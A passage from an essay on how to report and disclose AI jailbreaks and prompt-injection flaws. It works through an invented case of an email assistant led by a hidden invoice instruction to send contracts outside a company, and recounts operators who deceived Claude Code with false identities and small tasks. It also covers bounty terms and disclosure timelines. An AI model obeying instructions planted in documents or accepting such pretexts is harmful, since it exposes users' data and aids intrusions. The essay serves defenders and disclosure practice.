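Each mitigation needs its own test, both against the attack and on ordinary work. An assistant that refuses every outside document is immune to the attack but can't help with invoices. TAIRC cites work by Jia and colleagues, who tested earlier defences against adaptive attacks and measured their effect on normal tasks. The defences did less well than their makers had reported. Percentages also need context. Willison distrusts filters whose sellers claim they catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing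 grade in web security.

In the last field, the researcher states what they have withheld, why, and whom to ask for it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a detail is missing because it is dangerous or because nobody recorded it. TAIRC recommends keeping the exact payload and the full record of each run in a restricted file for the people who have to verify and repair the flaw. Child-safety experts gave Longpre and colleagues similar advice for cases involving illegal images, recommending that the reporter send the evidence to the proper authority and a sanitised description to everyone else.

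### The same attack in three reports

The first version of the email-assistant report consists of little more than the payload:

> This invoice makes the assistant email your contracts to a stranger: [withheld text]. Try it yourself.

A deployer who reads this can run a test immediately, which is an advantage. But the only fix the report suggests is to block those words. The administrator adds them to the mail filter and the test stops working, but the company is still vulnerable to the next invoice with different wording. The report doesn't point to the assistant's permission to send files.

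The second version is too vague to act on:

> We have found a serious prompt injection flaw in a popular AI email assistant that could expose sensitive data. Organisations should take care with untrusted content and review their AI security.

The reader can't tell whether their company uses the product. The most likely response is a message telling staff to be careful with invoices, which is useless because employees can't see the hidden instruction. A more nervous company might switch off all its AI assistants. That would stop the attack, but the company would lose every other use of them.

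The third version is complete without the payload. All of its details are invented.

| Field | Report |
| --- | --- |
| System, version and date | [Product name], web version, standard business settings, no visible version number. Tests ran from 3 to 5 August 2026 |
| Attacker's access | Anyone who can email an invoice to an employee. The attacker needs no account or password |
| Boundary | The content of a supplier's document may not cause the assistant to send company files outside the company |
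| Preconditions | The assistant can open outside attachments, search the mailbox for contracts, and send files to outside addresses without approval. Removing any one of these stopped the theft in all 50 trials. Changing the employee's request made no clear difference (9 thefts in 50) |
| Sequence of events | An employee asked for a summary of the morning's invoices. One invoice contained a hidden instruction. The assistant followed it, found a contract, sent it to an outside address and returned an ordinary summary |
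| Failed control | The vendor's documentation describes a scanner that should warn of hidden instructions in attachments. No warning appeared in any trial |
| Missing control | Nothing asked the employee to approve a file going to a new outside address |
| Trials and successes | 10 thefts in 50 trials (20%; 95% interval 11–33%), with the same text and a new session each time |
| Harm shown | A dummy contract reached the researcher's outside address, identical to the original |
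| Harm not shown | The researcher used no real files, did not test links or images as ways to send data out, and has no evidence that attackers have used the flaw |
| Signs for detection | In one task, the assistant opens an outside attachment, searches for a file the employee did not mention, and sends it to an address new to the company |
| Mitigation: block mail to outside addresses | The assistant tried to send the contract in 11 of 50 trials, and the mail server refused each time. The assistant completed all 40 ordinary summaries but could no longer reply to customers |
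| Mitigation: require approval | The assistant asked to send the contract in 12 of 50 trials, and the tester refused each time. The researcher did not test employees who were unaware of the attack |
| Withheld | The invoice text and the method of hiding it, because a reader could reuse them by changing one address. The vendor has both. Other requests go to [contact] |

After reading this version, the administrator restricts outgoing mail the same day, without waiting for the vendor. A company that needs the assistant to write to customers can require approval instead, knowing that approval depends on employees reading what they approve. Either company can also search its logs for earlier thefts.

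The blocked-mail result is stronger evidence than a bare count of no thefts in 50 trials. The assistant followed the invoice's instructions 11 times, and the server blocked the mail each time under a rule that ignores the wording. If the assistant had never tried to send anything, the researcher would have learned only that the text had failed.

Attackers do learn from the report where to look, and that a single text worked about one time in five. The researcher has to weigh that help when choosing a publication date, but cutting the boundary or the preconditions to avoid it would turn the report back into the second version.

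### Formats already in use

In April 2025 the coordination centre CERT/CC issued note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which names eight services affected by one jailbreak and seven affected by the other. The note also records when CERT/CC notified each vendor and reports that almost the same wording worked on all of the services, which is useful evidence of a shared weakness.

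The rest of the note is hard to act on. It explains how the jailbreaks work but gives no model versions, trial counts or failed controls, so a company that uses one of the services can't tell whether it is still exposed. CERT/CC writes under "Solution" that various vendors have provided statements and altered their services, but the page contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and records that six other vendors sent none. DeepSeek is also listed among the affected services, although its own entry reads "Not Affected".

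0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists jailbreaks from the company's bounty programme, each with a summary of the technique, a severity, a boundary, the models affected and a maximum score. All ten published entries have the severity "Low" and the boundary "Prompt Injection". 0DIN defines prompt injection as a way of inserting untrusted instructions, so the label names a class of attack rather than the rule the attack broke. It is also an odd label here, because the user is the attacker. The scores range from 73 to 100, but the list doesn't give the number of trials behind them.

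Some of 0DIN's summaries are almost recipes. Several name the disguise, its parts and even their order, though they omit the finished prompt. Since the missing payload is ordinary prose, a reader can write one to that description or have a model do it. Other entries name only a general kind of story and leave the reader much more to work out. The work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on style suggests that many first attempts would fail, but an attacker with a chatbot account can keep trying. A researcher can check which kind of summary they have written by giving it to the colleague who tries to rebuild the payload.

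If the colleague succeeds quickly, the writer can describe the model's mistake and leave out the disguise. For example, the writer could say that the model responded to the setting the user gave the request and didn't account for what the answer would let someone do. This description is less useful to someone building a filter, but they can get the details privately, and most deployers have no use for the disguise.

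The 12 reporting forms and schemes that Longpre and colleagues compared differed widely. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive reports wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce them. As a compromise, their own form, FLARE-AI, requires six fields and shows others only when relevant, up to about 30. It has places for the policy the flaw violates, the attacker's resources and the underlying causes, as well as optional reproduction steps and statistical measurements.

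FLARE-AI comes closest to the report in the table, but someone who fills in only the required fields could produce a report as thin as the CERT/CC note. Neither those fields nor the sample report in the paper has a separate place for the control that should have stopped the attack, so the reporter would have to put it in the description. The form's most useful feature for redaction is that it can send the full technical details to developers and only the public part to incident databases. It can also send one report to several vendors.

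ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for disclosing vulnerabilities, comes from ordinary software. ISO (2018) addressed it to vendors and confirmed it in 2024. According to ISO (2020), the elements of an advisory include an identifier, a date, a title, an overview, the affected products and the intended audience. The contents page from DIN, the German standards body, also lists annexes on what to request in a report and on example advisories. AI reports could borrow the field for the intended audience, since a writer who has entered "mail administrators" there is more likely to remember to include the signs that appear in the log. For an AI product, though, the list of affected products also needs preconditions and a success count, because the same product may be vulnerable in one company and safe in another.

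### A report with too little for defenders

Cox objected to red teams that publish too much, but Anthropic was criticised for publishing too little when it reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the type of activity in six phases of the operation. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

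The report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file hashes that other organisations can search for. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, found nothing in it to act on and said the techniques were standard and already detectable. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant with the same complaint. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with organisations it had information-sharing agreements with. Companies without such an agreement had no indicators to search for in their own logs.

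A writer on the security blog mbgsec (2025) argued that Anthropic had withheld the useful data while giving capable hackers a "blueprint" for the attack. The blueprint claim seems overstated, because Klein said that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and the report doesn't explain how to build it. But the complaint identifies a real danger. An attacker can learn from the overall design, while a defender may need a single address to search for, so a report can help attackers and still be too vague for defenders.

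Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had to step in and how reliable the output was. She also asked for prompts, code samples, failures and friction points. The prompts might have given readers a working jailbreak, but Anthropic could have published the failures with much less risk, and they might have taught defenders more. Anthropic wrote that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but didn't say which signal revealed it or how long that took. It also said it had improved its classifiers, but gave no test results.

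Anthropic could have stated the main lesson in three sentences. A user may not direct Claude to break into other organisations' systems if nobody has confirmed who the user works for. The attack depended on Claude accepting an unverified claim about who the operators were. Anthropic's checks should have detected the combined purpose of the tasks, but did so only once the attack was well under way. Busy readers probably won't work this out from the report, although most of it can be inferred with careful reading.

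Anthropic has since published more. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, has a heading for indicators of compromise. In a case involving fake dating apps, it lists web domains, a network address and app package names. Defenders can search for these, and none of them would help a reader jailbreak Claude.

### Whether anyone can reproduce such a report

A finding published without its payload is only partly reproducible, so critics can fairly object that readers have to take some of it on trust. A reader could put a harmless instruction of their own in an invoice and see whether the assistant follows it. If it does, that confirms the central claim without the researcher's text. If it doesn't, the reader has learned little, because the original wording might still work. Outsiders can therefore confirm a redacted report more easily than they can refute it, and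 a mistaken report may go uncorrected for longer than it should.

Printing the payload only partly solves this, because outsiders can't repeat the test once the vendor changes a hosted product. A dated record of every trial, which an independent tester checked while the flaw was still open, remains useful after that change. TAIRC accepts that outsiders need a way to challenge weak claims, and proposes a complete private record that authorised reviewers can inspect. The public report should name the reviewer and describe what that person reproduced.

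This approach works less well when the finding is about the wording itself. If a researcher claims that a particular string defeats ten models, the string is the evidence, and readers of the redacted report can't examine it. The researcher has to rely on reviewers to check it or wait until publication is safe.

### Whether vendors can play the flaw down

Another objection is that a vendor can dismiss a report more easily when the public can't try the attack. TAIRC concedes that vendors and institutions have sometimes used security as an excuse to suppress embarrassing results, and that a confidential annex can hide unwelcome evidence.

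In its statement in the CERT/CC note, DeepSeek dismissed the finding as a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and wrote that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reporter's example. DeepSeek may well have been right about the inventions. But the note contains no trial counts and no independent check of the output, so readers can't judge whether DeepSeek was correcting an error or minimising a problem.

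The complete report on the email assistant would be much harder to dismiss. Even if the vendor called the flaw a traditional prompt injection, it would still have to explain why a dummy contract left the mailbox in 10 of 50 trials, and customers could ask whether it had added the missing approval step. The vendor could still deny that the trials took place, so the researcher needs a recording and an independent witness.

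The same fields also make it harder for a researcher to exaggerate. Someone who has to fill in "harm not shown" can't easily claim, from one dummy contract, that every customer's files are at risk.

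## Who should receive the payload, and when

A researcher who leaves the invoice text out of the report still has a copy, and other people may have good reasons to ask for it. The vendor may need it today and an outside tester may need it next week, while the public may never need it.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each one independently has a 1% chance of leaking the payload. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for five recipients, 40% for 50 and 95% for 300. Before sharing the payload with someone new, the researcher should therefore know what that person will do with it that nobody who already has it can.

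### From one vendor to everyone

The vendor should get the payload first because it can do the most to fix the flaw. Sending it only to the vendor makes a leak unlikely, but it also leaves the vendor alone to decide how serious the flaw is and when to act. Officials may also need to know, though telling them first can leave the vendor unsure what was reported. During the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic had to work out which report the government was relying on.

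If the same payload works on several vendors' products, each of those vendors needs it. But sharing it with all of them means more people have it, and vendors work at different speeds. To limit how many people receive the payload, the researcher can test the other products first and contact only the vendors whose products fail.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC already knows whom to contact at many vendors. It can hold them all to one publication date and keep a dated record of who was told. But it adds a step and can't force a vendor to respond. Six of the vendors in its 2025 jailbreak note sent no statement.

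Vetted researchers can use the payload to check the claim and try to break the fix, and vetted deployers can use it to test their own settings. One or two researchers are usually enough to check a claim. Limiting the number of deployers is harder, since thousands of companies might have a good reason to ask for the payload.

Publishing the payload after a fix lets academics study it and customers check that the fix works. This does little harm if the vendor has removed the email assistant's permission to send files and no other assistant follows the instructions in the invoice. It does more harm if the vendor has only trained a filter.

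Publishing the payload immediately gives it to small deployers on the same day as everyone else, including attackers. The case for doing this is strongest when attackers already use the payload widely, because most of them would gain little from another copy. Even then, the researcher could immediately publish the boundary the attack crosses, the missing control and the signs to look for in logs without the payload, and most deployers could act on that information.

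### Reporting channels in late 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI vendors with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to give dangerous help with biology, and both require a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Accepted researchers get free access to a test version of the company's most advanced model, with its current classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. They may tell people about the programme and their membership in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share or publish whatever they submit.

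In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The round it replaced, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. To win the full reward, a researcher had to find a single prompt that got answers to five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

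Anthropic's programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks is much more open. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies, after restoring access to Fable 5, the only model the programme covers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers can tell other affected vendors, and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

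Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic's two programmes differ so much, since the US government had just forced the company to withdraw a model over a hacking jailbreak. That is plausible, but Anthropic could also argue that a leaked biological jailbreak might do irreversible harm, which would justify stricter terms for the prompts themselves.

They also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak. Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty policy rules jailbreaks out of scope, but it does give an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It is unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks.

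Anthropic's rules on telling other companies are inconsistent too. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one separately, and promises never to restrict such reports. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally ambiguous whether someone who submits a jailbreak under the biological NDA may warn a second vendor. Anyone with a jailbreak that works on several models should get written permission to share it with the other vendors before signing the NDA.

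Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme Google announced in October 2025 also excludes prompt injections, though Google encourages people to report both in other ways. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session but covered injections that secretly changed a victim's account. The invoice attack might well have qualified under those rules, so a researcher who finds something similar in a Google product should ask whether the new exclusion applies.

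Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools built into Google's product. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had nowhere to describe the method. A separate form, for illegal content, came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither is suitable for reporting a universal jailbreak, because the vendor needs to see the method as well as a few bad answers.

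Vendors can also pass jailbreaks to one another. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until they publish those figures, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume the others will hear about it.

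FLARE-AI, the reporting form released in July 2026, can send a submission directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so an outsider without personal contacts can reach several vendors at once. The project is new, though, and vendors can ignore it.

### What smaller vendors accept

The companies that build applications on these models have their own policies. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors, from model providers to makers of data science software. It found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

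Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%. These can't be shares of all 264 vendors, because only 48 mentioned AI. Flaws described in traditional security terms were in scope most often, in 90% of cases, which is a practical reason to describe the boundary carefully. An application maker with no policy on prompt injection may still accept the same flaw if it is reported as a way for an outsider to steal a customer's contracts.

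Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group whose policies don't discuss AI. Many of these vendors make generative AI applications, as the email assistant's vendor does. The researchers also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved harmful content, which vendors' policies often exclude. The results describe policies from 2025, and some vendors have probably changed theirs since.

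In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute offered advice on running such programmes in the Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. As summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a vendor should clearly define what counts as success, address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. The two bodies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

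Rowe warns in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a vendor without mature security management may mishandle the reports it receives. A researcher who sends a payload to such a vendor risks a leak with little chance of a repair. If a vendor publishes only a general contact address, the researcher can first send the redacted report, ask who handles such flaws, and send the payload when that person replies.

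The UK bodies left open how public the programmes should be and how vendors should handle attacks that transfer between models.

### Why vendors want secrecy

Some of the secrecy in the bounties is easy to defend. Each programme pays people to find text that could get a model to help with a biological weapon, and posting it on the day of discovery would make it available to everyone before the vendor could respond. Anthropic also keeps its test questions and the details of its classifiers secret. Otherwise, people could tailor jailbreaks to the questions or look for gaps in the classifiers.

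Permanent silence about a jailbreak is harder to defend once the vendor has fixed it. The exact text may still be dangerous, since someone could rework it or use it on another company's model. But that doesn't justify stopping the researcher from telling the public that a universal jailbreak existed, how long it worked and when the vendor fixed it. Vendors don't like to admit that an outsider has beaten their safeguards, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current NDAs protect vendors' reputations more than they protect the public.

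Anthropic follows different rules when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Anthropic could reply that a patch removes a software flaw completely, whereas a jailbreak can return in another form. That justifies keeping a jailbreak's text private for longer, but not leaving even a general account without a publication date.

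Strict terms can also drive researchers away. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some jailbreakers post their findings on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a Hacker News user who was interested in the subject of OpenAI's biological bounty but called signing an NDA "a lot to ask". One comment is weak evidence that capable researchers are staying away, but any who do may publish payloads that the vendor could have received privately.

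Vendors have other reasons for excluding jailbreaks from their programmes. Google considers them a long-term problem that a bounty can't solve, and any company that openly invites reports of bad answers will get a great many. It can screen out many of these by accepting only repeatable methods and asking for the number of trials.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to make four changes now. NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They should also let researchers inform governments and other affected vendors. Vendors should publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with a way to appeal to an independent expert. Programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm. Vendors should also regularly share jailbreak data and defences.

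So two of the strongest critics of the NDAs would still keep the prompts secret. They disagree with the vendors mainly about the rest of the report.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would prove their identity and submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it against a common standard, with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then set a limited embargo, help vendors share defences, and let the researcher publish with credit when the embargo ended. Participating vendors would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occurred, how serious they were and how long each model's vendor took to fix them.

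This would remove much of the vendors' control over grading and dates. Gleave's experience at FAR.AI suggests that the change would help even established testers. He and Barton-Cooper report that vendors listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

The clearinghouse's large collection of working jailbreaks would also make it an obvious target for theft. It could reduce that risk by deleting texts that no longer work and giving each vendor only the jailbreaks that affect its products. It would have to decide what to do when one vendor fixed a jailbreak in a day and another needed three months. Waiting for the slowest vendor would let that vendor set the publication date for everyone. The clearinghouse could instead publish a general account on a fixed date and keep the prompt private, which would warn the slow vendor's customers without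 giving attackers the text.

If vendors fund the clearinghouse, published figures, outside graders and funding agreements that a vendor couldn't cancel after a bad result would help protect its independence. But the clearinghouse doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows whether vendors would send staff, share data or accept a grade they disliked.

### When the vendor does not answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address the company gave for model problems. He included screenshots of several seriously harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He had received only an automated reply by the time he and Gleave published their essay in August 2026, about nine months later.

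This is his own account, and it doesn't show whether anyone at xAI read the message or quietly changed the model. But a reporter who gets no answer can't know that either, or whether it is safe to publish. A vendor could remove most of that uncertainty with a two-line reply confirming receipt and giving a date for the next message.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of vendors' silence, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence that vendors worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill to limit it. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony doesn't show that any vendor has ignored a report for this reason, and reports would also go unanswered if nobody was checking the inbox.

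Under its security bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. A researcher who followed such a rule with an unresponsive company would never publish. It is better to name a publication date in the first message and state what will and won't be published then.

If a week passes without a reply, the researcher can try another address at the vendor and then go to a coordinator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to approach people they knew at vendors to get attention, which most researchers can't do. A coordinator with the right contacts can reach the vendor for them, and its record of unanswered messages can show that someone tried to warn the vendor if the vendor later denies it.

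xAI's silence is worth publishing because customers can use it when choosing a supplier. Barton-Cooper named the company, the month and the kind of harm, but did not publish the jailbreak. His account gave attackers little help, since FAR.AI's testers had already shown they could break a later xAI model for less than $300. Publishing the prompt would have put more pressure on xAI, but also endangered people who had nothing to do with the company's silence.

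### Deadlines when no full fix exists

A disclosure deadline normally gives the vendor time to fix the problem, but a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and tries instead to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce. A researcher who waits for a perfect fix may never publish, but one who publishes everything on day 90 will give attackers a payload that may still work.

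Setting separate release dates for the report and the payload avoids this problem. The redacted report can have a fixed date, because customers can act on it even if the vendor hasn't finished its fix. The payload can stay private until it and its close variants no longer work, and the researcher can set a date to test them.

Threatening to print the payload is useless against a vendor that has no fix to offer. If the vendor could add an approval step but refuses, customers can follow the redacted report's advice to add one themselves or switch products, and losing customers is serious pressure too. Some researchers will object that only the threat to print the payload makes vendors hurry. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure speeds up patches, but they didn't isolate the effect of exploit code, so their finding doesn't settle whether these researchers are right.

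A vendor can often act faster on a hosted product than on ordinary software. Sangfor, for instance, updates its filter within a day of preparing its examples, but redesigning an assistant's permissions could take months. The UK's AI Security Institute gave six weeks' notice before publishing its jailbreak paper, which seems a reasonable starting point for a hosted product. The table applies a similar period to the email assistant. Its dates are suggestions, and the researcher should release the public report sooner if attackers start using the flaw.

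| Day | Recipient | What the recipient gets | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The assistant's vendor | The full report, with the invoice text and the planned publication date | None |
| 3 | Vendors of other email assistants | The same | The researcher's tests show that the text works on their product |
| 7 | CERT/CC | The full report and a record of every message sent | A vendor has not replied, or the text affects several vendors |
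| 14 | An independent tester | The invoice text and the record of all trials | Both sides accept the tester, or the vendor has not replied |
| 45 | The public | The redacted report and the tester's result | None |
| 135 | The public | The invoice text, if the researcher still sees a use for it | Every affected vendor has closed the routes by which files can leave |

A vendor might ask for more time on day 40. If it can show what it has built and name a release date, a short extension may protect more customers than publication would. If it only repeats that the problem is difficult, the researcher has no reason to expect another month to help.

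If the researcher finds on day 135 that a vendor has blocked the original text but two of ten reworded versions still get through, the text should stay private. The researcher can publish the test result, so that customers know the repair is incomplete, and set another date to check.

### Proving the claim without printing the text

If the text stays private for months, or for good, the public has to rely on other evidence that the attack worked. Independent replication is the best evidence, provided the tester controls the test. For the email assistant, the tester could set up a new account whose mailbox holds a dummy contract containing a random 12-digit code that only the tester knows. The researcher sends the invoice, and the tester asks the assistant for a summary. If the researcher can then read out the code, the contract must have left the mailbox, because the chance of guessing it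 is one in a trillion. The tester can repeat this 50 times with new codes and publish the number of successes.

To check that a chatbot jailbreak is universal, the tester should choose a few forbidden questions that the researcher hasn't seen and ask each one in a new chat. Anthropic gives its accepted participants the questions in advance, so a participant could find a jailbreak that works only on those questions. The tester should publish how many answers contained dangerous detail but not the answers themselves, which may be more harmful than the prompt.

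Readers still have to trust the tester, so the report should name the tester and disclose who paid for the test. If the vendor rejects the result, it can have its own tester run the same payload.

A published hash, like the one for the withheld Megamos paper, can also show that everyone received the same text. The vendor and the tester each calculate the hash of the file they received, including its added random string, and compare it with the published one. If both match, neither can later claim that the other used a different version.

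The date of the hash is only as reliable as the place where the hash is posted. A researcher can change the date on their own website, so it is better to post the hash somewhere that keeps public records or to send it to a coordinator on the first day.

The hash doesn't prove that the text works, that the researcher wrote it, or that nobody else had it earlier. It can even mislead, because someone could publish separate hashes of 100 guesses, wait to see which guess worked, and reveal only that one. Hashing the complete record of trials before giving it to the tester offers some protection, because the researcher can't delete failures from the record afterwards, but it doesn't expose failures that the researcher never recorded.

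Managed access lets more people examine the text over time, and the holder can require each recipient to store it securely and delete it by a set date. This works for academics who want to study the wording, but less well for a deployer that only wants to know whether its own assistant is vulnerable. The holder could run the test for the deployer and return only the result, but the invoice would still have to arrive in the deployer's mailbox, where an administrator could open it and copy the hidden text.

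The vendor of a hosted assistant could run the test on a copy of each customer's settings, with a dummy mailbox, and tell the customer only whether the contract leaked. A school or a two-person company would then learn whether it was at risk without being vetted or receiving the payload. The customer would have to trust the vendor's result, though an outside tester could check a sample. Nobody can do this for companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they have to design their own tests from the redacted report or apply for the payload.
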